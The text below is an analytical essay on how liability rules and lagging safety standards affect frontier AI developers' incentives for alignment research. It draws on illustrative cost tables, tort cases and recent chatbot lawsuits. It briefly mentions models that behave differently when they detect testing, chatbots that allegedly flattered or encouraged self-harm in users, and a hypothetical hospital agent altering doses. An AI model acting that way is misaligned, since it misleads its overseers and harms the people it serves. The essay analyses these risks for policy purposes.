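All three industries had long accident records. Researchers could predict hearing loss from decades of factory noise, and the CPSC could estimate from hospital reports that saws injure about 30,000 people a year. That estimate made the calculation about the $150 brake possible. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for a check on a frontier model's actions, because too few injuries have been recorded and each new model may fail in new ways.

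The products also stayed the same long enough for courts to examine them. Riegel's experts pointed out that cotton had burned in the same way for hundreds of years, so another expert could make a copy of the pyjamas years later and burn it in front of a jury. *Gryc* ended more than ten years after the fire, and *Osorio* six years after the injury. A ruling six years after an AI accident would probably concern a model its developer had retired long before. It could still affect how developers manage risk, but it would be little help in deciding which safeguards the latest models need.

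The safer alternatives were also easy to test. A laboratory can push a probe into a saw blade and measure the cut, and the saw reacts to the probe as it would to a finger. But some alignment problems have no proven remedy to compare with the old practice, and a model that detects a test may behave differently in use.

New safeguards could reach existing users faster in AI than in any of these industries. A large table saw lasts more than 20 years on average, so a new standard leaves millions of old saws in workshops. But a developer that runs its model on its own servers can add a safeguard for every user at once.

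## How does a lagging standard change the return on alignment work?

If following a lagging standard protects a developer from damages, alignment work beyond the standard costs money without reducing what the developer would owe. If courts are willing to hold a developer liable even when it has met the standard, the extra work can still pay for itself. But a developer that couldn't pay the damages from its worst failures may do only what the standard requires, however courts treat compliance.

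Economists usually study such choices with a simple model of accidents. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) describes an injurer that can spend money on care to make an accident less likely. The social goal is to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. The injurer wants to minimise the cost of care plus the damages it expects to pay. A liability rule works well if it leads the injurer to choose the level of care that is best for society.

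### A $10 billion failure

Suppose, with invented figures, that a frontier developer is preparing to release an AI agent and a serious alignment failure would cost other people $10 billion. "Standard care" means meeting the published standard, for example by documenting a risk assessment and running a fixed list of tests. "Best care" adds a second model that checks the agent's actions, and research on whether the agent behaves differently when its inputs look like a test.

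| Level of care | Cost of care ($ million) | Probability of failure | Expected harm ($ million) | Total social cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special care | 0 | 3% | 300 | 300 |
| Standard care | 20 | 2% | 200 | 220 |
| Best care | 80 | 1% | 100 | 180 |

Best care costs $60 million more than standard care and prevents another $100 million of expected harm, so it is worth the extra money. This conclusion depends on the probabilities, which nobody knows precisely for a new model. If best care reduced the risk only to 1.5 percent, it would prevent another $50 million of expected harm at an extra cost of $60 million, and the old standard would be good enough.

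The developer's own costs depend on the liability rule. In the table below, q is the probability that a court will require best care rather than just compliance with the standard.

| Liability rule | No special care ($ million) | Standard care ($ million) | Best care ($ million) | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full protection at the standard | 300 | 20 | 80 | Standard care |
| Strict liability | 300 | 220 | 180 | Best care |
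| Negligence | 300 | 20 + 200q | 80 | Best care if q is above 0.3 |

With full protection, the developer stops at $20 million because its damages are already zero and spending another $60 million would not reduce them. Shavell likewise argues that a company won't buy a safety device, even a cheap and effective one, if it knows courts won't blame it for leaving the device out.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm it causes, so its costs match society's and it chooses the level of care that is best for society. This holds only if victims always sue and win, and the developer can pay.

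Under negligence, best care pays if it costs less than standard care plus the expected damages:

80 < 20 + 200q, so q must be above 0.3

The calculation assumes that a developer that takes best care is never found negligent, and that one found negligent pays for the whole loss. Courts may instead award damages only for the extra harm that carelessness caused, a distinction that Calfee and Craswell (1985) draw in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*. Standard care leads to $100 million more expected harm than best care, so under this rule the condition becomes 80 < 20 + 100q, and the threshold for q doubles to 0.6.

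The legal weight of a standard determines q. Full immunity makes q zero, a rebuttable presumption lowers it, and the usual US rule that a standard is only evidence leaves q higher. Nobody has measured q for AI developers. It could well be above 0.3 in a state that follows *The T.J. Hooper*, but it would be lower if jurors relied on a certificate because they couldn't follow the engineering. The strict liability row fits few American AI cases, since design-defect claims in the US work much like negligence claims.

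Legal protection also affects whether the developer releases the agent at all. Suppose the developer would receive all of the agent's benefits, worth $100 million. Under strict liability it would not release the agent, because its costs would be $180 million even with best care. With full protection it would release the agent and keep $80 million, while other people bore $200 million of expected harm. Even a negligence rule that always required best care would not prevent the release, because the developer would spend $80 million on care and pay no damages. Courts applying negligence don't usually ask whether a company should have produced less.

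Developers also have commercial reasons to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to other companies, which bear some of the costs when the model is unsafe. These companies will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. In the example, best care would be profitable even with full protection from liability if it raised revenue by more than $60 million.

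This works only if customers can judge the risk. Shavell shows that companies would take the right care without any liability if customers were fully informed, but would have no reason to take care if customers couldn't tell one company's product from another's. He expects businesses that buy often and in large amounts to judge risks better than ordinary consumers, which is encouraging for AI sold to businesses. But customers have little reason to pay for protecting strangers, and many victims of a $10 billion failure might never have bought anything from the developer.

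### When the developer can't pay

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it can't pay the full amount it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes this situation. If the developer in the example can pay at most $2.5 billion, it treats the $10 billion failure as a $2.5 billion one.

| Liability rule | No special care ($ million) | Standard care ($ million) | Best care ($ million) | Developer's choice |
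|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full protection at the standard | 75 | 20 | 80 | Standard care |
| Strict liability | 75 | 70 | 105 | Standard care |
| Negligence | 75 | 20 + 50q | 80 | Standard care, whatever q is |

Best care would still prevent $100 million of expected harm compared with standard care, but under strict liability it would save the developer only $25 million. Under negligence, best care would be worth its cost to the developer only if q were above 1.2, which is impossible because q is a probability. Updating the standard's legal weight would therefore not change this developer's choice, because the limit on what it can pay removes most of the reward for better care.

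More generally, if the developer can pay at most A, best care pays under negligence when q is above $3 billion ÷ A. A developer with $5 billion needs q above 0.6, and one with less than $3 billion will never choose best care. Under strict liability, the developer needs more than $6 billion. Best care can be worthwhile for a developer with less money under negligence because it frees the developer from damages altogether, while under strict liability it only halves the chance of having to pay them.

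Shavell notes that this problem can affect large companies too, especially for precautions that matter only in a catastrophe, such as an extra concrete shell around a nuclear reactor's core. Some alignment work is similar. A safeguard against an agent's everyday mistakes reduces claims that the developer can pay, while research into rare but disastrous behaviour mainly reduces claims too large for it to pay.

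Victims who don't sue, or can't prove what caused their harm, have a similar effect. If a wealthy developer under strict liability expects to pay for only half of its failures, standard care costs it $120 million and best care $130 million, so it stops at the standard. With these figures, best care is cheaper only if the chance of having to pay for a failure is above 60 percent.

A legal limit on damages can also make a rich developer behave like a poor one. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends limiting the liability of developers with a federal safety certificate, following the Price-Anderson Act, which limits liability for US nuclear accidents. If the certificate required only standard care and the limit were $2.5 billion, the developer would take no more than standard care, as in the table. If the certificate required best care, the limit would give the developer a reason to take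 it.

Compulsory insurance is another possible remedy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) explains that risk-based premiums make a company pay for its expected losses in advance, even if it could never pay for the accident itself. Full cover sold at cost would be $200 million with standard care and $100 million with best care, so best care would again save the developer more than the $60 million it costs. But the insurer has to be able to tell the two levels of care apart. If it checks only for a certificate and charges every certified developer the same premium, best care again costs $60 million and saves the developer nothing.

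### Research on methods that don't exist yet

So far, we have assumed that the developer could buy best care. Suppose instead that nobody has invented it, and that a $15 million research project has a 50 percent chance of doing so. The new method would reduce total social cost from $220 million to $180 million, so the project's expected value is half of $40 million, or $20 million. The project is worth funding because this exceeds its $15 million cost.

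A developer under strict liability would fund work on an alignment method because it would receive the whole saving, but a developer fully protected from liability would not, because it would never use the method.

Under negligence, the developer spends $20 million on standard care before the invention and owes no damages, because that care is the best available. If the project succeeds and courts then require the new method, the developer has to spend $80 million, so success raises its costs by $60 million. Courts that always required the best available care would therefore give the developer no reason to improve it, even though their standard would never lag.

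The developer might still do the research if it expected a rival to make the discovery anyway, or if it could sell the method. Under negligence, the developer also gains from research that makes required care cheaper. If courts require best care and the developer finds a way to provide it for $50 million instead of $80 million, it saves $30 million. If meeting the old standard is enough to protect it from liability, the same discovery saves it nothing, because even the cheaper version of best care costs more than the $20 million needed to meet that standard.

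In *Innovative Negligence Rules*, Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2014) study a related problem, in which a court may be able to see which technology a company uses but not what it cost the company to switch. For a frontier developer, switching might delay a release or make a model less capable. When courts can't verify switching costs, setting due care at the ordinary optimum may lead to too little or too much adoption. Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni conclude that courts should set due care above or below that optimum, depending on whether the new technology reduces or increases expected harm.

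Their 2013 working paper goes further, recommending strict liability where the injurer is the one who can adopt a technology that reduces expected harm, as in the research example. It also recommends judging companies by the safety they achieve rather than the money they spend, so that a company that finds a cheaper way to be safe keeps the benefit. Under a standard that prescribes particular tests, by contrast, a company gets no credit for reaching the same result by another method.

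Strict liability isn't always better than negligence. *Innovation and diffusion in risky industries under liability law* compares the two rules in a model with one innovative company and one non-innovative company, where the new technology affects both the cost of prevention and the probability of an accident. In this model, the better rule depends on the kind of innovation and on how the regulator behaves.

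Even strict liability leads to too little research if other developers can copy the results. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, argues that markets produce too little knowledge about safety precautions because many people can benefit from it without paying. Suppose one of five developers could invent a method that would save each of them $40 million. The method would be worth $200 million in total, but an inventor that couldn't charge the others would gain only $40 million, so it would turn down the project if it cost $50 million, even if success were certain. Hemel adds that lawsuits also produce knowledge about precautions, because they reward people for finding out how an accident could have been avoided. A rule that ends cases early would therefore reduce the knowledge that lawsuits produce.

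### The penalty for replacing the usual method

Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that courts' reliance on custom works like a tax on innovators and a subsidy for those who copy conventional methods. In their example, a doctor invents a better way to stabilise the heads of car accident victims. Out of every 1,000 patients, the customary method injures 50 and the new one injures 20, at the same cost. Yet doctors who use the customary method might win every lawsuit, while those who use the new one might have to pay for all 20 injuries.

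A lagging standard can penalize an AI developer for adopting a safer method. Suppose that developers that follow the standard are fully protected from liability, and that any other developer is liable for whatever goes wrong. The standard's tests cost $20 million and leave a 2 percent chance of failure. A new method also costs $20 million but reduces that chance to 1 percent. If the developer switches, it loses its protection and takes on $100 million in expected liability, which raises its total cost to $120 million. It therefore keeps the old method, even though the new one would halve the risk for the same testing cost.

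The developer could avoid the penalty by doing both, but would then pay for both. This matters when a safeguard loses value over time. If reading a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, a developer might want to spend that money on a different kind of monitoring. If the standard still required the old check, the developer would have to keep spending the money on it.

The penalty is smaller where courts treat a standard only as evidence. The new method halves accidents, so it lowers expected liability as long as the chance of losing a lawsuit after a failure is less than twice what it would be with the old method. Jane's case is also extreme, because custom has traditionally protected doctors more than other defendants. Parchomovsky and Stein themselves say a large improvement will probably reach the market despite the extra liability. They worry more that companies will choose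 small changes to familiar methods over something really new.

### Effort that auditors can see

The calculations above assume that a court can tell standard care from best care, but often it can't. Shavell gives the example of drivers checking their mirrors. Checking more often prevents accidents, but a court can hardly find out how often a driver usually checks. It therefore leaves the frequency of checking out of due care, and negligence law gives drivers no reason to check more often. Shavell also describes a doctor who listens carefully to a patient's heart but worries that a court won't believe the doctor did so. The doctor may order an unnecessary electrocardiogram because it leaves a record.

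Much alignment work is harder to verify than a heart test. An auditor can count the tests a developer ran, read the minutes of its risk meetings and check who signed them, but will find it much harder to tell how seriously the researchers looked for deception. Careful and careless teams may write very similar reports if neither finds anything. Good behaviour in a test is also ambiguous if the model had picked up signs that it was being tested. And a research project may have been a sensible investment even if it produced no result that anyone can inspect.

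Suppose the developer takes standard care, can pay for the whole loss, and expects a 25 percent chance that courts will look past the standard. Its expected damages are $50 million. It has another $15 million to spend and is considering two projects.

| Project | Effect | Expected harm prevented ($ million) | Developer's saving under negligence ($ million) | Developer's saving under strict liability ($ million) |
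|---|---|---|---|---|
| More records for auditors | Lowers q from 25% to 15% | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Research that outsiders can't see | Lowers the probability of failure from 2% to 1.5% | 50 | 12.5 | 50 |

Under negligence the developer pays for the records and skips the research, although the research would prevent $50 million of expected harm. Under strict liability the developer does the opposite, because a court only needs to determine the cause and size of the harm, without judging the developer's effort.

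Real records usually have some safety value, so the contrast would be less sharp in practice. Still, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec found a similar problem in US law that reduces companies' liability if they have "effective" internal compliance systems. She found little evidence that such systems prevent misconduct, and growing evidence that they may largely be window dressing. Her article isn't about AI, but ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 also focus on an organisation's internal processes.

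Outsiders can easily observe some alignment work. They can check whether a second model monitors the agent, and an independent tester can run new tests on the agent itself. Open-ended research and the judgement of when to keep looking are the hardest to observe.

### What a standard can add

A lagging standard can still do good if some developers would otherwise do nothing. In the example, moving a careless developer up to standard care reduces total social cost by $80 million, while holding a careful one back from best care adds $40 million. The standard therefore reduces the total if it improves more than one careless developer for every two careful ones it holds back. This assumes all developers could cause equally large failures. If the most careful developers also have the most capable models, holding each one back could add far more than $40 million.

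A wealthy developer that understands the law has a strong reason to take standard care, because doing nothing costs it $300 million in expected damages. The gain comes from developers that don't know what careful practice looks like, don't expect anyone to sue, or have little money to lose. Suppose a small developer can pay at most $1 billion in damages. Under strict liability, doing nothing costs it $30 million and standard care costs $40 million, so it does nothing. If meeting the standard fully protects it from liability, standard care costs only $20 million, so it meets the standard.

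For this small developer, courts can be too willing to look past the standard. Under negligence, its cost of standard care is $20 million plus q times $20 million, which exceeds the $30 million cost of doing nothing when the probability q is above 0.5. A wealthy developer needs q above 0.3 to choose best care. In this example, the results are good for both developers only when q is between 0.3 and 0.5.

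Clear standards can also prevent waste, because companies that don't know what courts will require may spend too much on care. In Shavell's example, courts are equally likely to overestimate and underestimate a company's care. Companies take more than the ideal level of care because being wrongly found negligent would cost them much more than they could save by taking less care and hoping to escape liability. Suppose our wealthy developer could spend $110 million to reduce the chance of failure to 0.8 percent. That is $30 million more than best care and reduces expected harm by only $20 million, so it adds $10 million to total social cost. But the developer will spend the money if there is more than a 30 percent chance that a court will demand it. A standard set at best care and accepted by courts would prevent that waste. A standard that protects developers at $20 million of care would also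 prevent it, but would add $40 million to total social cost because developers would take too little care.

Calfee and Craswell show when uncertainty leads to too much care or too little. Let x be the amount of risk a company takes, L(x) the expected harm and F(x) the chance that a court will hold the company liable. At the socially best level of risk, x*, the company's net gain from taking slightly more risk is:

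[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

The term before the minus sign is the extra harm the company expects not to pay for, and the term after it is the cost of a higher chance of being liable for all the harm. The company takes too much risk if the result is positive and is too careful if it is negative. When a lagging standard gives full protection, a company that takes slightly more risk than it would under best care is as safe from liability as one that takes slightly less. F and F′ are then both zero, so only L′(x*) remains and the company always takes too much risk.

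Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) argues that combining safety standards with liability is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack perfect information about risks and liability is weaker when victims don't sue or injurers can't pay. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that damages go unpaid. In its model, companies take too little care if they are sufficiently uncertain about what courts will require, as with a new technology such as genetic engineering. A mandatory minimum then leads them to take more care, and the optimal minimum is generally below the level of care that is best for society.

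A low minimum standard can lead a developer to take more care than the standard requires. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that courts will require no special care, a 25 percent chance that they will require standard care and a 25 percent chance that they will require best care. Standard care then costs it $70 million including expected damages, which is less than the $80 million for best care. If a regulator makes standard care compulsory, the developer rules out the most lenient possibility and considers the other two equally likely. Standard care now costs it $120 million, so it chooses best care even though the regulator doesn't require it.

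That result depends heavily on what the developer infers from the rule. If it thinks the minimum means courts will be satisfied with standard care, the chance that they require best care stays at 25 percent, and the developer takes only the minimum care. Kolstad and colleagues chose the proportional adjustment because it was the simplest, and say that their results about regulation depend on it. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the published article, completed the argument by adding what they call a mild premise. A minimum can also do harm by leading companies that already take too much care to take even more.

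The model also assumes that the minimum is compulsory and that complying with it is not a complete defence. A voluntary consensus standard is compulsory only if a regulator adopts it or courts treat it as a minimum. If a legislature made compliance a safe harbour from damages, q would fall to zero and the developer would go back to spending $20 million.

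## Can studying a model's flaws increase its developer's liability?

Studying a model's flaws can increase its developer's liability if the developer finds a serious flaw and releases the model anyway. In a negligence case, the court asks what the developer knew or should have known. A developer that investigates more than its rivals may therefore have to take more precautions than they do. But not looking for flaws is also risky, because a court can hold a developer responsible for dangers that a careful company would have discovered.

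Suppose two developers sell hospital agents that meet the same published standard. The first also tests its agent in simulated wards, which the standard doesn't require, and finds that the agent sometimes changes a dose when two doctors' orders conflict. The second never runs such a test. Later, each agent injures a patient in this way. The patient injured by the first agent can prove that its developer knew about the danger, while the other patient has to prove that a reasonable developer would have run a similar test, which is hard if no standard mentions it and few companies do it. The trial judge in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* reasoned similarly when he expected two better-informed employers to protect their workers' hearing sooner than others.

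### When it pays to look

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer can spend $5 million on a study with a 20 percent chance of revealing a flaw in its agent. Repairing the flaw would cost $40 million. An agent with the flaw has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm.

Expected harm without the study: 0.2 × 0.1 × $1 billion = $20 million

Expected cost of the study and any repair: $5 million + 0.2 × $40 million = $13 million

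The study is worth doing for society. If it revealed the flaw, the developer would repair it, because releasing the agent unrepaired would mean $100 million in expected damages. But when deciding whether to do the study, the developer compares an expected cost of $13 million with the study to $20 million × u without it, where u is the chance that a court would make it pay for a flaw it never knew about. The study saves the developer money only if u is above 0.65.

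If nobody knows how to repair the flaw, the developer would have to withdraw the agent. Assuming the agent would have earned $60 million, the study then costs the developer $17 million on average, and u has to be above 0.85.

### How safety findings reach a court

In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, so test results, emails and minutes of risk meetings can all become evidence. A system card is easier to get because the developer has already published it.

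Both sides in a lawsuit can use the same testing programme to support their case. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him, is suing OpenAI. Ramakrishnan reports that the family alleges the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. In its answer, OpenAI cites its public safety scorecard as evidence that the model passed thorough testing.

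A plaintiff can also argue that a developer broke its own safety framework, but many frameworks are too vague for that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve developers' frameworks and found that vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54 percent, triple the current median. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that plaintiffs may present aspirational language as a duty the company failed to meet, and recommends realistic policies that a company can show it has implemented. This advice is sensible, but a cautious lawyer could also use it to argue for promising less.

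Plaintiffs have had less success arguing that a public commitment created a new duty. Syngenta sold corn seed with a genetic trait that China had not approved. Farmers who sued the company said that China then rejected US corn, which lowered prices even for farmers who had never used Syngenta's seed. They argued that Syngenta owed them a duty because it had voluntarily undertaken to follow an industry policy on launching genetically modified crops. In *In re Syngenta AG MIR 162 Corn Litigation* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas rejected that theory because the Kansas rule on voluntary undertakings covers only physical harm, and the farmers had lost money. Other parts of their negligence claim survived.

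The ruling would help an AI developer if its agent caused purely financial losses in Kansas, but not if the agent injured a patient. The patient would seldom need this theory anyway because, according to Lawfare, frontier developers already owe a general duty of reasonable care to everyone whose person or property they foreseeably put at risk.

### How mock jurors treat companies that weighed the risk

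In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors (GM) over a fire in a Chevrolet Malibu that severely burned six people. In *Corporate risk analysis*, the economist Viscusi attributes the award partly to GM's own analysis of fire risks and of what design changes would cost. He wanted to know whether jurors would punish a company even if its analysis was sound.

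*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) summarises two experiments, one with 489 people eligible for jury service and one with 206. Each group read a different version of a story about a car company that could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million on a safer electrical system. In every version, the company had kept the old design and the courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation. After reading standard instructions on punitive damages, participants said whether they would award any and, if so, how much. The last two rows of the table come from the second experiment.

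| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis that valued each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis that valued each life at $3 million, the federal regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had led to safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

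When a company's analysis used the regulator's higher value for a life, the median award was ten times as large as when the company had done no analysis. Viscusi suggests that the jurors treated the company's figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it. MacCoun replies in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the result is unsurprising after the controversy over the Ford Pinto, in which Ford had rejected an $11 safety change based on a similar calculation. Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that state judges made fewer errors than jurors. This is somewhat reassuring for companies, because judges can reduce an excessive award.

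The experiments don't show that doing no analysis protects a company. Even when the company had done none, 85 percent of participants wanted to punish it. Participants also answered a survey individually, whereas jurors hear a trial and deliberate together.

The company may also have made the wrong choice. At $3 million per life, saving ten lives was worth $30 million, less than the cost of the redesign. But by 2015 the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $9.1 million, which would make the benefit $91 million. Inflation explains only part of the difference. GM's real analysis also undervalued lives. Viscusi calculates that moving the Malibu's fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car and produced about $77 in safety benefits, if GM had used a value for life from the economic research of the time. The jury may have punished GM for a bad decision as well as for the analysis behind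 it.

For AI, the results are most relevant to a developer that finds a danger, weighs it against the cost of a safeguard and decides not to act. None of these versions involved the company finding a flaw and fixing it before anyone was hurt, which is what a developer usually hopes alignment research will let it do.

Viscusi argues that such verdicts probably helped make GM reluctant to discuss safety in later years. In 2014 the company recalled cars with an ignition-switch defect that had caused 13 documented deaths. Its 315-page investigative report mentioned no safety-related studies, and GM had told officials to avoid the word "defect". Viscusi's explanation is plausible, though one company's history can't rule out other causes. GM's silence didn't protect it from a $35 million fine, or from recalls for ignition switches and other defects that reached 29 million vehicles.

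### What companies leave out of security reports

Cybersecurity offers evidence of how lawyers handle investigations that could end up in court. After a cyberattack, companies often have an outside lawyer hire the technical investigators. Attorney–client privilege can then keep the investigators' communications with the lawyer out of a later lawsuit. A related rule can protect documents the investigators prepare because litigation is expected.

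*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews conducted between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. None of the 23 lawyers said they always encouraged a final written report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases. Many of the lawyers had become more cautious after court decisions in 2020 made them doubt that privilege would protect these reports. One lawyer obtained a written report about 75 percent of the time before the Capital One decision and at most 25 percent of the time afterwards.

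Some lawyers also kept recommendations out of the reports. One worried that a client would follow only three of nine recommendations and then suffer another attack that one of the other six would have prevented. Lawyers were more willing to order a full report when the company's security had been good. The reports that exist may therefore make companies look more careful than they were, while companies with the worst security have the least written record to learn from.

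Schwarcz and colleagues caution that interviews can't establish how common these practices are or exactly what causes them. But the lawyers were describing their own work, so their accounts are better evidence of how companies respond to litigation than an experiment with imaginary cases.

An AI developer could copy this approach after an accident. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), see no reason to think AI will avoid the problem, but this is a forecast, since they have no comparable interviews with AI developers. They recommend changing liability and disclosure rules so that companies learn from incidents instead of burying the findings.

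Ordinary alignment research would be harder to keep confidential under attorney-client privilege. Researchers test models mainly to improve them and decide whether to release them, so a court may not accept that the tests were part of legal advice. Privilege also doesn't cover the underlying facts. If an agent changed doses in a simulated ward, discussing it with a lawyer present would not make that fact secret. Publishing the results would normally give up any protection for them, so a developer that relied on privilege would have a reason not to share its research.

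### What the threat of lawsuits discourages

Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits can discourage a developer from testing its models, weighing the results carefully, disclosing them and investigating further. Records of this work can help a plaintiff show that the model caused the harm. They can also show that the developer knew about the risk, which may lead to punitive damages.

This problem is familiar from lawsuits over toxic chemicals, but he considers it particularly serious for frontier AI. Much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies, so everyone else depends on them to discover the risks. In many other industries, regulators give manufacturers a separate reason to test their products, but he finds that pressure weak in AI.

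Strict liability would not solve the problem, in his view, because it gives a developer even more reason to avoid evidence that its model caused harm. Suppose a developer can run a model on its own servers or publish the weights for anyone to download. Its server logs might show that a hacker used the model in an attack, but if the hacker runs a downloaded copy, the victims may never be able to prove it. Choosing the riskier kind of release could count as carelessness under negligence, but that argument makes no difference under strict liability. The earlier calculation, in which strict liability rewarded research that outsiders couldn't see, assumed that victims could always prove what caused their harm.

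Ramakrishnan bases his argument on what a self-interested company would do and supports it with experience from other dangerous products. He gives no examples of AI developers cancelling research because of lawsuits, and he accepts that a company can use its research to show that it took reasonable care.

### Why not looking is also risky

Not knowing about a flaw is a poor defence when other companies already run the test that would reveal it, especially in states such as New Jersey that hold manufacturers to an expert's knowledge. If the first hospital developer publishes its simulated-ward test, the second will find it harder to claim that nobody would have thought of it. Publishing can therefore help a careful developer by leading courts to expect the same test from its rivals. The case against pleading ignorance is much weaker when nobody has done the research yet.

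Deliberately avoiding a test can expose a developer to more liability than never thinking of it. A manager who cancelled a test for fear of the result might look recklessly indifferent to other people's safety, which could bring punitive damages. In the numerical example, if punitive damages doubled the bill, the study would pay for itself once u was above about 0.33 instead of 0.65. But the patient would need evidence of why the manager cancelled the test, and privilege might cover the legal advice behind the decision. If nobody ever proposed the test, there may be no evidence that anyone deliberately avoided it.

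A developer that did no research would also lose its best defence. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer responded to a lawsuit by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Each developer instead said that it had taken reasonable precautions. OpenAI could not have cited its scorecard if it had not tested the model.

Disclosure laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois limit developers' freedom to keep quiet, and the EU's AI Act requires developers to test the most capable models. But developers still decide how far to investigate beyond what these laws require.

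*Catastrophic Liability* argues more optimistically that better documentation can both make frontier AI safer and reduce developers' costs. A company with good records can more easily show that it acted responsibly. This argument is convincing for a developer that acts on what it finds. But if the records show that the developer left a serious flaw unaddressed, they are more likely to increase its costs.

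### Which effect is likely to be stronger?

Liability probably encourages tests that rivals commonly run or that the law requires, because a developer would struggle to justify skipping them. On balance, it probably discourages alignment research that is more exploratory. A lagging standard makes this worse if it leads courts to expect less testing, because a developer that never looked for flaws is then more likely to escape liability.

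Even so, liability will probably affect what researchers write down and share more than whether they do the research. Developers need to know how their models behave in order to improve and sell them. In cybersecurity, companies kept hiring investigators after the 2020 decisions, but many stopped asking for written reports. A similar change in AI could do considerable damage, because other researchers can't check or build on unrecorded findings.

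There seems to be no direct evidence of how large this effect is. Published system cards can't settle the question because they don't show which tests a developer decided not to run or which results it left out. Confidential interviews with developers' lawyers and safety researchers, like those in the cybersecurity study, would help, as would an experiment comparing how jurors treat a developer that never looked for a flaw and one that found it, tried to fix it and only partly succeeded.

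## How much pressure does liability put on frontier developers today?

Liability gives frontier developers a strong reason to protect individual users, especially children, but only a weak reason to prevent the largest alignment failures. Families and US states have sued over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, violence or delusions, and the companies have changed their products while such cases were pending. A catastrophe caused by a misaligned model could cost more than any developer or insurer can pay.

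### The lawsuits so far

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began talking to chatbot characters on the Character.AI app in April 2023. He died by suicide the following February. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google. Google had employed the founders before they started the company and later rehired them.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case before trial, arguing mainly that the constitutional right to free speech barred the claims and that the app was not a product. The judge ruled that the app was a product as far as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

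That distinction could matter for alignment. A missing age check is a flaw in the app, whatever the chatbot writes. But if a model harms someone by flattering or manipulating them, the developer can argue that the claim is about expression rather than a defect. The hospital agent in the earlier example would probably be easier to treat as defective, because it changed a dose rather than only producing text.

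The judge also relied on safety concerns from 2021, when Google employees warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text and Google refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot. She held that this could support an inference that Google knew the later product was defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the court could not yet consider what Google had since done to correct the problem. Plaintiffs are already using companies' internal safety discussions against them.

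In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle the case before it reached a jury, along with four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the court filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms. The 2025 ruling therefore remains preliminary.

OpenAI now faces dozens of private lawsuits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In one, brought by Adam Raine's family, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue the company, and the Canadian province of British Columbia followed in September. On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts.

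Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI. They accuse it of breaching consumer protection laws by designing ChatGPT to be too agreeable and by misleading consumers about its safety. They want civil penalties, damages and changes to the product. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the developer can show that they are aligned with human values.

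No party or court in these cases appears to have relied on conformity with an AI standard. *Garcia* ended too early for conformity to matter much, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true. OpenAI has cited its own safety scorecard and its protections for young users in its defense. The closest example is still *Benavides*, where Tesla cited a driving-automation standard but faced a large verdict anyway. Predictions of how much weight a jury would give an AI standard therefore still rely on evidence from other industries.

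### Did the lawsuits change the products?

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters, and it introduced a new age-checking system. This came a year after Garcia sued and five months after the judge let her claims continue. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also investigating how chatbots affect children, so the timing does not show which pressure mattered more. Lawsuits plausibly contributed, since the company was restricting some of its own customers.

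In August 2026, two months after Florida sued, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. A product with several new features probably takes longer than two months to plan. The earlier lawsuits by families had more time to influence it.

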